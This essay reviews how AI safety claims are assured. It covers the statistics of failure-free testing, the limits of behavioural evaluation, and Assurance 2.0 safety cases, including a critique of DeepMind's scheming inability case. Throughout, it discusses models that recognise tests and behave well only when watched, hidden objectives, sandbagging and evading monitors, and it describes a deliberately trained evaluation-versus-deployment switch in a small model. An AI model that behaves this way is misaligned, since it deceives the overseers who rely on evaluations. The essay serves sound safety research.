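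One failure raises the total number of demands needed for the same confidence to 6,636. In practice a regulator would also insist on a repair. Littlewood and Wright object to letting the repaired system start the test afresh, because any system, however bad, will eventually pass if it gets enough attempts. Under one of the rules they examine, a system that fails on its 1,000th demand must complete another 5,635 without failure after the repair. The same objection applies to a developer who retrains a model after a bad evaluation and then runs the evaluation again.

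The number of failure-free trials needed to demonstrate a low failure rate grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) gives a figure of 4.61 million trials for a rate of 1 in a million. Even that rate may be too high for a popular service, since 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 failures a day. If the failure is catastrophic and the company wants 99% confidence that the expected number is below one a year, it needs about 168 billion failure-free trials, equal to 4.6 years of the service's traffic.

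Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion about systems that run continuously. An observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a system run for $t_0$ hours without failure should give it a probability of

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

of running for another $t$ hours. When $t$ equals $t_0$, this is one half. Even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore require a billion hours of clean testing, unless the observer has strong evidence of another kind to begin with.

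Testers can now gather more evidence by running many copies of a system at once. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the testing software is reliable and correctly recognises a failure. For language models, the grader is often another model. If it misses a subtle kind of sabotage, even a billion clean results are little evidence that the system doesn't commit sabotage.

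Researchers have found ways to partly avoid the need for huge samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, in which testers make bad outputs more likely and then correct the estimate for that increase. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, even if that probability is tiny, and extrapolates to the worst queries in a much larger deployment. The tail-risk study found that rewording a harmful query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so such estimates can be fragile.

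### When the sample is wrong

This arithmetic assumes independent trials drawn from real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if the results may be correlated, an assessor needs further evidence to rule out pessimistic explanations of a clean record. Evaluation awareness is one such explanation. Suppose an assessor initially sees a 10% chance that a model would recognise every test, behave well in them and misbehave elsewhere. Such a model would pass all 4,603 trials, just as a safe one would, so the clean record can't bring that probability below 10%.

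Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a general version of this problem. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a test input triggers the unsafe behaviour, $\delta$ the probability that an input in real use does so, and $L$ the extra harm when it happens, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any way of estimating the risk in use from $m$ random tests, the expected error for either a safe model or an unsafe one is at least

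$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that developers tested almost entirely without snow. Suppose that snow appears in 1 of every 100,000 test drives but in a fifth of a customer's drives, and that the car always fails in snow. In 10,000 test drives there is a 90% chance of no snow, in which case this car has the same record as one that handles snow perfectly. The formula puts the error at 4.5 percentage points or more, whatever statistical method the developers use.

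Srivastava concludes that worst-case assurance also needs other safeguards, including interpretability, and shows that evaluators can estimate the risk if they have a probe of known accuracy. But these evaluators also get inputs from real use, which the evaluators in the first theorem lack. Anyone with those inputs could run the model on them and score the outputs. The first theorem therefore counts more against unrepresentative tests than against behavioural evidence in general.

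### Building a test that resembles use

There is fairly encouraging evidence that a representative test can be built for ordinary chat, though critics of the behavioural approach can reply that building one may be impossible. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. A detector classified these replays as tests about as rarely as it did real conversations. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half between models, the replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

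The predicted rates were less reliable. Overall they were no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, although they did better where the rate had changed substantially. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between their replay software and the live service, differences that engineers can probably reduce.

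Agents are harder to replay because what they do depends on files, tools and networks that change as they work. An unreleased agent with access to live systems could also cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools, using the original files and records of past tool calls. A third model, asked to pick the real run from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Outsiders don't have these records. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a study of audits in which an AI model invents the whole scenario. Models in that study rated the audit as less realistic than a matching real transcript 95% of the time. Using more computation per message and the software of a real deployment narrowed the gap substantially.

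None of this helps much with the rarest catastrophic failures. As Williams and colleagues point out, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a replay of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. Past conversations also contain few opportunities for a catastrophic failure that only a more capable model could cause.

For some claims there may be nothing to replay. Vishwarupe and colleagues mention tasks that exist only as tests, such as custom-built attack scenarios, for which no deployment-like version makes sense. They propose restricting or withdrawing the claim in these cases. A developer could still report that the model refused to sabotage a simulated power station in 500 trials, but couldn't conclude anything about real power stations from that.

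Marking a claim undetermined is the right response to missing evidence, but it makes giving precedence to behaviour less useful where the stakes are highest. Claims about common failures in chat can pass an audit, while many claims about catastrophic acts will end up undetermined. Developers also have an incentive to reword claims until they pass. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose publishing both the original and the reworded claim, but admit that this works only if readers notice the weaker wording.

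They also worry about who decides what counts as realistic use. If the developer alone decides, the audit may approve whatever the developer had already planned to do, so they want independent auditors to be able to challenge the choice. Yet the best evidence about real use is in the developer's private records, as the WildChat comparison showed. Even outsiders who can run behavioural tests on their own often need the developer's help to find out whether the tests resemble real use.

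A company that withdraws a claim still has to decide whether to deploy the system. If it can't say how often the coding agent would try to leak secrets in real use, more tests of the same kind won't provide an estimate, but a proof that the sandbox blocks the leak might make that estimate less important.

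## The case for matching each kind of claim to its own method

Domain separation matches the method to the kind of claim, whereas a precedence rule applies one ranking of methods to every claim. Before collecting evidence, a company decides what kind of claim it wants to make, and this determines which evidence may support it. Behavioural evaluations could support the claim that the coding agent rarely games its visible tests, and a proof could support the claim that the sandbox blocks leaks. Neither would count towards the claim that the agent has no hidden plan to steal data. The company would need evidence from the model's internals to support that claim, or it would have to drop it.

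Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose a scheme of this kind for AI regulation in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Their scheme covers behaviour and internals but leaves out formal proof.

| Claim | Behavioural evidence | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model's bias or lack of robustness stays within a limit | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a certain capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
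| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model is not deceptive | Insufficient | Needed |

Seth and Sankarapu call claims like the first two "decomposable" because testers can break them down into specific measurements. Singapore's AI Verify toolkit, for example, measures bias and robustness against metrics fixed in advance. The last two are absence claims about properties a model could have without showing them. Interpretability is needed to settle such claims, but Seth and Sankarapu don't think it is mature enough to do so on its own.

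A developer who cites clean test results as proof that a model has no hidden objective offers what has been called fragile assurance. A safety claim is fragile if an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. Publishing the tests might let others check the results, but they would still be the wrong kind of evidence to show that the model has no hidden objective.

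### Different models with the same test record

The lower half of the table relies on the previous section's point that a model which recognises every test and behaves well in all of them has the same test record as a safe model. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises this as a theorem with three assumptions.

1. Evaluators see only the finite set of interactions $H_E$ that their tests $E$ can produce.
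2. A model's behaviour may depend on a cue $z$, such as the format of a prompt, that carries information about whether this is a test.
3. There are two models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, that behave identically throughout $H_E$ and differently somewhere outside it.

If there are finitely many possible cues, the probability that model $\theta$ produces a particular test transcript of $n$ exchanges is

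$$P_\theta(\text{transcript}) = \sum_{z} \Pr(z \mid E) \prod_{k=1}^{n} q(x_k \mid c_k)\, \pi_\theta(y_k \mid c_k, x_k, z).$$

Here $x_k$ is the evaluators' $k$-th input, $y_k$ is the model's reply, $c_k$ is everything exchanged before that input, and $q$ is the probability that the evaluators choose $x_k$. Only $\pi_\theta$, the probability of each reply, depends on the model. By the third assumption $\pi_\theta$ is the same for both models, so every transcript has the same probability under both, and repeating the same tests can't tell them apart.

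The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption and doesn't strictly need the second. Santos-Grueiro offers two examples that bear on whether such pairs of models are realistic. In the first, a simulated agent has to cross a grid that contains lava and a bridge. Guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of the deployment layouts. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut whenever it detects few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

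For the second example, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, to output a "refuse" label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced deployment. After training on about 1,500 examples, the model did this every time on new requests. This shows that such switching is easy to train on purpose, but not that developers produce it by accident. The switch usually failed when Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions. The model then gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two-thirds of them, so testers who varied their wording would have noticed that something was wrong.

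Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can diverge. Let $I(Z;R)$ be the information, in nats, that the model's cues carry about whether it is in a test or in use. The probability of any action can then differ between the two settings by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}.$$

If the cues carry no information, the difference is zero, which is a good reason to make tests realistic. The limit is less helpful for rare disasters. Cues that carry 0.005 nats of information would let a model guess correctly at most about 55% of the time, but they still allow a difference of 10 percentage points.

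The theorem doesn't justify dividing the table into two halves, because it applies to bias too. A model can treat men and women alike in every tested case and differently elsewhere. The two halves differ because a model with a hidden objective would gain from behaving well in tests, whereas ordinary bias has no particular tendency to disappear under observation. This distinction is plausible, but it is a judgement about what training produces.

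This weakens one of Seth and Sankarapu's replies to their critics. Some critics think that better behavioural tests, combined with safety cases, can give regulators useful limits on risk, as in aviation and medicine. Seth and Sankarapu agree for decomposable claims. For absence claims, they reply that engineers know much more about how aircraft and medical devices fail than about how AI systems fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions the aircraft and devices will meet. The reply works against a safety case based only on tests. But Anthropic's argument about unknown misalignment, described earlier, also drew on how the company trained its models and on training processes it had deliberately made go wrong. The table has no column for such evidence, which helps in judging whether a well-hidden objective is likely to arise.

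Internal evidence could distinguish some models that tests can't. The agent that looks for guardrails has to work out how many there are, so its internal states may differ from those of the safe agent even while both act safely. But the original argument still applies if evaluators see only a summary of those states, such as a probe's score, because two models can match on that too. A back door made of neurons that stay inactive until a trigger appears might not change any activations during the tests. Santos-Grueiro recommends internal access to narrow the possibilities, but doesn't claim that current tools provide robust guarantees.

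### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu argue that laws and guidelines now assume checks that nobody independent is in a position to carry out. For each legal or policy instrument $i$, they let $A_i$ be the level of access to the model that its accepted evidence assumes, and $V_i$ the highest level that independent evaluators routinely get. The audit gap is the interval between $V_i$ and $A_i$. The scale, adapted from Casper and colleagues, has five levels:

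- behavioural access, which allows only queries;
- documentation;
- grey-box access, for example to activations;
- white-box access to the weights, training data and training process;
- inspection by a state body with legal powers.

An instrument is green if evaluators already have the access it assumes, amber if a special arrangement could provide it, and red if evaluators have no such access at scale. Of the inventory's 21 entries, 17 are laws, conventions and guidelines from 13 jurisdictions, and the other four are comparisons, including a vetoed Californian bill and the AI companies' own safety frameworks. Sixteen entries are amber and three are red. Singapore's framework is part green and part amber, and a UN resolution has no rating. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four entries against the original legal texts, and acknowledge that the ratings are partly normative because they depend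 on a judgement about what access evaluators should be able to get.

The ratings don't follow from the definition. Eight of the amber instruments assume only behavioural access, which evaluators already have, so they should be green under the formula. California's SB 53 is red even though the evidence it accepts consists of developers' own tests and documents. Seth and Sankarapu explain that such evidence can't verify the absence of hidden objectives. Their objection is to the strength of the evidence and has little to do with who can see the model. Much of the "audit gap" is therefore the second kind of fragility.

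The distinction matters because better access would close only one of the two gaps. Seth and Sankarapu give two replies to critics who see access as the real problem. Evaluators mostly use the access they have to run behavioural tests, and even someone with the full weights would find them hard to interpret because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. They are right, and the point has become more pressing since the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* entered into force on 10 August 2026. The Act lets the Commission request a model's source code and weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it, but a regulator with all of these would still need a method for finding a hidden objective.

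### What the European code and the Californian law require

The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* calls for providers of the most advanced models to run evaluations that are at least state of the art and suited to the risk. The examples it lists are nearly all behavioural: question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. An appendix adds that evaluation teams, including outside ones, should have access to activations and gradients "as appropriate", and that evaluators should minimise the risk of a model deceiving them. The code therefore allows for internal evidence but doesn't specify any claim that needs it. It gives formal methods even less attention, mentioning "high-assurance quantitative safety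 guarantees" only in a list of possible safety measures.

Providers must then explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. One of the risks is loss of control, and the code lists misalignment and deception among its possible causes. The code does not require providers to show that their models are free of either.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess dangerous capabilities and how they use third parties to do so, but it does not prescribe any kind of evidence. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. When developers release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The law does not mention hidden objectives, but it does treat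 some deception as a reportable incident. A developer has 15 days to report that a model deceived the developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this happened outside a test designed to elicit it and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 does have civil penalties, contrary to what Seth and Sankarapu write. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Violations include materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

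Neither text, then, requires proof that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu infer this requirement because they think a report about catastrophic risk means little unless the developer can rule such objectives out. But a developer could argue that its controls would prevent a catastrophe even if the model had a hidden objective, as do advocates of AI control, who design safeguards on the assumption that the model may be hostile. Seth and Sankarapu reply that control limits risk only while the safeguards work, whereas laws often concern the model itself. The two texts don't support that reply, because both are mainly about risk and how companies reduce it, and the European code even lists sandboxes as a protection against models stealing their own weights.

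Seth and Sankarapu concede that many instruments may deliberately hold companies accountable for their procedures instead of requiring proof of the outcome. The mismatch they describe seems clearer in developers' voluntary claims. For example, Anthropic calls unknown severe misalignment "very unlikely", which is close to claiming that it is absent, and no statute required that wording.

### Adding internal evidence

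Seth and Sankarapu propose that legal texts should state what behavioural tests can and can't establish, so that a clean test record doesn't count as proof of safety. They also propose that regulators should set different standards for decomposable claims and absence claims, and that voluntary arrangements for outside groups to test models before release should include some kinds of internal evidence.

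They describe a pilot for the last of these. The developer makes a claim of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", for example that it refuses to give detailed help with making bioweapons. Alongside ordinary refusal rates, it supplies three results:

- a probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt calls for a refusal;
- an activation-patching experiment, in which researchers replace some activations with those from another input to find the components that refusals depend on;
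- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that the mechanism appeared during that training.

An independent body sets minimum standards in advance, such as a probe score of at least 0.95, where chance is 0.5. The evaluator repeats the analyses with a fixed amount of computing power, inside secure hardware that keeps the weights hidden, and publishes the outcome whatever it is.

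The pilot is sensible, but its example is a claim about behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu allow only claims that evaluators can check on a held-out set of cases, and "the model has no hidden objective" is hard to put in that form. A successful pilot would show that outsiders can reproduce internal findings, but the claims in the lower half of the table would still have no method.

That makes the charge of immaturity hard to rebut. In an earlier paper, *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025), Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu acknowledged that several different internal explanations may fit the same behaviour, that the methods scale poorly, and that auditors could fall for "explanation theater", convincing stories that fail under scrutiny. Seth and Sankarapu now answer that this is why they propose a voluntary pilot, and that researchers have had narrow successes when laboratories cooperated. This is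 a good argument for running the pilot but a poor one for writing "needed" into law today, since a rule that required internal evidence for absence claims would in practice forbid those claims. They partly accept this, saying that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

Seth and Sankarapu regard another objection as the strongest: that their proposal would replace fragile behavioural assurance with fragile internal assurance. A probe can give consistent readings that have nothing to do with why the model behaves safely. They answer that the three results can be checked against one another. But the before-and-after comparison requires the model as it was before safety training, which companies may be reluctant to share. Seth and Sankarapu class this comparison as aspirational, along with full activation patching on models with more than 405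 billion parameters. That leaves mainly the probe for the largest models. Even where all three methods are available, the comparison may track the same direction in the activations that the probe uses, so one mistake could affect both, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it appears.

Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if, over two or three years, ordinary evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives without internal evidence, or if the three results proved no better than good behavioural tests at distinguishing aligned models from misaligned ones.

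### Claims on the boundary

Some of the most important claims are hard to place on either side of the table. Seth and Sankarapu list "narrow capability bounds" among the claims that tests can often support, and "bounded catastrophic capability" among those that tests can't. A claim that a model can't help a novice make a particular pathogen could be either. It is specific enough to test, but it is also an absence claim, and a model might underperform on purpose. In *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, Grey and Segerie (2025) say that benchmarks often fail to establish true upper bounds on what models can do. This is a problem for the European code, under which providers are to define levels of risk by capability, including at least one level that the model has not reached.

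The definition of a term can also change which method suits a claim. The code defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, so behavioural tests can largely assess it. Seth and Sankarapu treat it as a hidden property of the model. Whoever writes the definition therefore has a large say in which evidence counts, and a developer would naturally prefer a definition that its existing tests can support.

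A further difficulty is that evidence too weak to establish a claim may be quite enough to refute it.

| Claim | What could establish it | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | One success in a test | Very little, since testers may not have tried hard enough |
| The model can't do X | No finite set of tests, though internal evidence may help | One success |
| The model has no hidden objective | No established method | One clear case of the model pursuing such an objective |
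| The sandbox never sends secret data out | A proof, if its assumptions hold | One confirmed leak |

The right-hand column lists observed behaviour as insufficient for three of the four claims, including the one about hidden objectives. A regulator who took "insufficient" to mean "irrelevant" would discard the evidence most likely to expose a false claim. Domain separation is therefore much more convincing as a rule about which evidence can support a claim than about which evidence can count against it.

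Matching each claim to its own method also gives little help to a company with several pieces of weak evidence. Suppose the coding agent has passed realistic tests, a mediocre probe has found nothing, and the training records look clean. None of these is enough to show that the agent has no hidden objective. To decide whether to release the agent, the company needs to know how much doubt the three leave together.

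## The case for deciding conflicts one by one within a safety argument

Under adjudication, a company with several weak results about one agent would write down the argument from each result to the decision, then look for the step that a contrary result calls into question. It could do this without ranking the methods or listing which method suits which claim. The same probe reading might undermine one claim and be irrelevant to another. Lee and colleagues are similarly flexible about methods. They sort evidence for AI safety cases into seven families, including empirical, mechanistic and formal, but expect the families to overlap in real cases.

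Assurance 2.0, developed by the safety engineer Robin Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby, is a detailed method for building and judging safety arguments. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets a demanding standard called indefeasibility, which requires assessors to consider every credible doubt so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that could change the decision. The paper is mainly about conventional systems such as flight controls and nuclear plants, and it presumes that developers understand almost completely how their system works, but nobody understands large language models that well.

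### From a test result to a claim about use

Developers start with a top claim and break it into subclaims until each is simple enough for evidence to support. At every step, the subclaims together must entail the claim above them. They rarely do so on their own, so developers add a side-claim stating the condition that makes the step valid. For example, if they divide "the system is safe" into one subclaim per hazard, the side-claim is that they have found all the hazards and considered them in combination. If the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the claim above, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the step is fallacious or that a subclaim is missing.

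Lee and colleagues think safety cases for AI need statistical reasoning and inference to the best explanation as well as deduction. Their position is closer to a purely deductive one than it seems, because a statistical step becomes deductive once the developers add a side-claim such as "the tests are representative of real use". The uncertainty remains, but reviewers can see which sentence contains it and ask for evidence.

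Evidence in a safety argument first supports a claim about something measured, and a further step turns this into a claim about something useful. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with the bullet holes that the US Army Air Force counted in aircraft returning from combat in the Second World War. There were 1.73 holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. These measurements were accurate, but the obvious conclusion, that the fuselage needed more armour, was wrong. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that the sample contained only planes that had survived. Planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, so the engine was the part to protect.

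For the coding agent, a simple case might look like this.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The agent is safe enough for routine programming in the sandbox for the next three months. |
| Subclaim A | It games visible tests in fewer than 0.3% of real runs. |
| Subclaim B | The sandbox never sends secret data to an outside server. |
| Side-claim for the division into A and B | No other hazard is serious enough to matter. |
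| Measured claim under A | The agent gamed the visible tests in none of 1,000 test tasks. |
| Side-claim for the step from the measured claim to A | The tasks are typical of real work, the hidden tests catch gaming, and the agent behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. |

Writing the case out exposes a problem before any evidence conflicts. The first side-claim is false, because the agent could also write a subtle security flaw into a file it is allowed to edit. The company needs a third subclaim about such flaws and has no evidence for it yet.

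### Adding a doubt to the argument

Assessors record a reason for doubt as a defeater and attach it to the claim or step it threatens. Suppose the company's interpretability researchers find that an internal representation associated with being tested is active on nearly all of the 1,000 tasks. This finding is a defeater of the step from "passes tests" to "behaves well in use", because it casts doubt on the condition that the agent behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. It does not contradict the measured claim, since the agent did pass, and it does not affect subclaim B, which depends on the proof about the sandbox.

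Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, subclaim A now counts as unsupported, even though nobody has yet shown that the agent behaves differently when it is being evaluated. If investigators confirm that it does, the subclaim will still be unsupported, but not shown to be false, because an agent that gamed no tests during evaluation and 0.2% of them in real work would still satisfy it.

Assessors can also answer a defeater with another defeater. Someone might object that the hidden tests miss some gaming, citing the probe's high scores on twelve of the tasks. If reviewers read those twelve runs and find only shortcuts that the agent started and abandoned, they have refuted the objection for those runs. The exchange stays in the record, so the next assessor doesn't have to start again.

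Assessors first check that the steps follow and the premises are credible, and look for defeaters and resolve them. Only then do they put a number on their confidence in the whole case. Bloomfield and Rushby leave the number until last partly because of a study by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who examined 12 proposed ways of calculating confidence in assurance cases and got implausible results from all of them by altering the proposers' own examples. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods were trying to check the logic and measure confidence at once. In their own calculation, deleting a branch of the argument raises the computed confidence, so an assessor who skipped the logical check could improve the score by leaving out the hardest subclaim.

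### How well does the evidence discriminate?

A less formal use of probability comes earlier, when assessors judge individual pieces of evidence. Asking how confident they are in a claim after seeing a test result isn't enough, because they may have been just as confident before. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several alternatives, including a measure that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed for wartime codebreaking:

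$$\log\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}.$$

The numerator is the probability of seeing the evidence $E$ if the claim $C$ is true, and the denominator is its probability if the claim is false. If the two are equal, the measure is zero and the evidence does not help decide whether the claim is true. With base-10 logarithms, a value of 1 means that the evidence multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 10. Assessors reluctant to name probabilities can choose from a verbal scale, on which "certain" stands for 1, "neutral" for 0.5, "surprised" for 0.1 and "very surprised" for 0.01.

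To apply this to the coding agent, suppose for simplicity that there are two possibilities. Either the agent practically never games tests, or it does so in 5% of ordinary runs. A well-behaved agent is almost certain to produce a clean record on 1,000 tasks. A gaming agent could realistically do so only by recognising the tests and holding back. Before anyone looks inside the model, an assessor would be very surprised by this, so the clean record has a weight of

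$$\log_{10}\frac{1}{0.01} = 2.$$

Then the researchers report that the model represents nearly every task as a test. The assessor still doesn't know whether a gaming agent would hold back, but is now neutral about it, and the weight of the same record falls to

$$\log_{10}\frac{1}{0.5} \approx 0.3.$$

If the assessor began with odds of 9 to 1 that the agent was well behaved, the same clean record that would have raised them to 900 to 1 under the first estimate raises them to only 18 to 1 under the second.

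The internal finding needs the same scrutiny, because a well-behaved agent might recognise tests just as easily as one that games them. Recognition makes it possible for the agent to hold back during tests, which weakens the test record, but it is poor evidence that the agent does so. An assessor would therefore be wrong to treat the finding as a sign of bad intentions, or to dismiss it because the agent behaved well.

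These probabilities are invented, and real ones would be hard to defend. Having to estimate the denominator is probably the more valuable part of the exercise, because a developer with a thousand clean results may never have asked how likely those results would be if the agent were unsafe.

### Four ways to answer the doubt

The company could try to remove the doubt by repeating the tasks inside copies of real projects where the representation stays inactive, or by suppressing the representation and rerunning the original tests. Suppose a gaming agent that held back the first time would have only a one-in-ten chance of showing no gaming in the repeat. A repeat with no gaming would then raise the odds from 18:1 to 180:1. The one-in-ten estimate needs its own evidence, because the suppression might fail or might damage the model so badly that it could no longer game anything. If gaming appeared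 in 4% of the repeated runs, the company would have confirmed the defeater and would need to change the case or the agent.

A second answer is to narrow the claim. "The agent rarely games tests that it recognises as tests" is well supported but almost useless for deciding on release. If the company has replayed real bug-fixing sessions, a claim limited to small bug fixes would be more useful. The company would then have to bar the agent from other work, because otherwise people would use it for tasks that the safety argument doesn't cover.

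The company could add another argument leg, for instance that gaming would do little harm because a separate team checks every change before it ships. Engineers could support this by planting changes they know to be gamed and counting how many the team catches. The agent's ability to recognise tests doesn't affect that count, since the agent takes no part in the exercise. But the new leg has its own defeaters. The engineers may not have planted the kinds of gaming the agent would use, or the checkers may become less careful after months of clean changes.

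Finally, the company can accept the risk and say so. Bloomfield and Rushby allow this only when the chance that the doubt is justified, combined with its worst consequence, falls below a threshold for concern. They also require someone to track the total, since ten minor doubts might be tolerable where a hundred would not. With the odds at 18 to 1, a manager could reasonably accept the remaining 1 in 19 chance if the worst outcome is a faulty internal tool and a day of repairs. Those odds are far too low if the code controls a car's brakes. Feakins and colleagues point out that in established industries, a designated "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

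Part of this process could be automated. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes software that combines safety results by fixed rules and blocks any release that breaks a set policy. In one example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 receive a joint score of 0.6. The software would suit teams that release new versions every week. Its rules can also make one result conditional on another, so a company could program it to disregard test scores when there are strong signs that the model recognised the test. But someone would have to foresee that doubt to write the rule, and people would still have to choose among the four answers.

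### The review of Google DeepMind's case

Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. The case claimed that a misaligned AI model used inside the company could not cause severe harm. As the reviewers describe it, the argument has two branches. The first is that, to cause such harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness (roughly, knowing what it is and where it is running). The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, because it did poorly on tests of both.

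The reviewers had trouble working out what DeepMind was claiming. The top claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, but the argument concerns only harm through scheming. "Internal deployment" could mean use at DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or regarded it as research.

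They also disputed the first branch's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a coding error cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million within 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the premise as worded. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold. Both were also accidents, so they show that oversight can miss one disastrous change, but are weaker evidence about whether a model could carry out a long campaign of sabotage without exceptional stealth.

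Many of the tests in the second branch were similar. In nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without editing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim much support, one about covering tracks and one about evading a monitor. They concluded that the evidence moderately confirmed that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tests, but only weakly confirmed that the model lacked them in deployment.

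Evaluation awareness was one of the defeaters left open. DeepMind had acknowledged that a model might recognise the tests or underperform on purpose, but the reviewers found no experiment or argument that addressed this. A model with enough situational awareness to recognise such a test could deliberately fail it, so the result supports the claim that the model lacks this awareness only if one already assumes the claim is true. The tests also record only actions. A model that leaves the configuration file alone may not understand its situation, or may understand it and choose not to act, and DeepMind did not use interpretability to distinguish the two.

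The reviewers never assessed confidence in the whole case because its logic was incomplete and several defeaters were unresolved. They compared how likely the test results would be if each claim were true and if it were false, but published only verbal ratings. They explained that the probabilities were too subjective and that the pieces of evidence overlapped. The main disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing, which no calculation would settle. The reviewers valued the exercise because it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but described its outputs as "not directly useful".

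There are two reasons to be cautious in drawing conclusions from the review. First, the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, unlike the evaluation group METR in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, so some of the material they found missing may exist but be unpublished. Second, team members had already raised many of the objections when they first read the case on their own, before the structured analysis began. They had just studied the method, which may have helped, but six experts reading carefully might have found many of the same problems without it.

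### A trial at an imaginary robotics company

Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield, who had both worked on the review, then tried to build a case themselves with four new colleagues. Their paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), is mainly about whether the person who approves a system understands the argument for it. The team invented a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people and whose chief executive wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write the robots' code. Four team members spent 12 weeks playing the safety experts and the decision-maker.

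They first looked at whether RobotCorp could use DeepMind's case as a ready-made component of its own. DeepMind's case had too many open defeaters and was about harms of a billion dollars, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. It also assumed Google's internal oversight, which a customer doesn't get when it buys the model.

The team responded by narrowing the claim and adding new legs. They restricted the agent to the product development team, and added controls to monitor its code, make the robots resilient to harmful code and shut down affected systems. They also replaced the decision to deploy with a less critical one, whether to invest in developing these controls and gathering evidence about them.

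Their list of 18 defeaters includes the possibility that a model recognises an evaluation and adjusts its behaviour. They rated this as highly serious for the inherited argument that the model is incapable of scheming, but inapplicable to the argument that RobotCorp's controls would contain it. The same doubt can weaken some claims more than others, which a general ranking of methods would not show. But "inapplicable" is too strong. If RobotCorp tests its monitors by having the agent try to evade them, an agent that recognises the test could make only a feeble attempt, which would make the monitors look more effective than they are.

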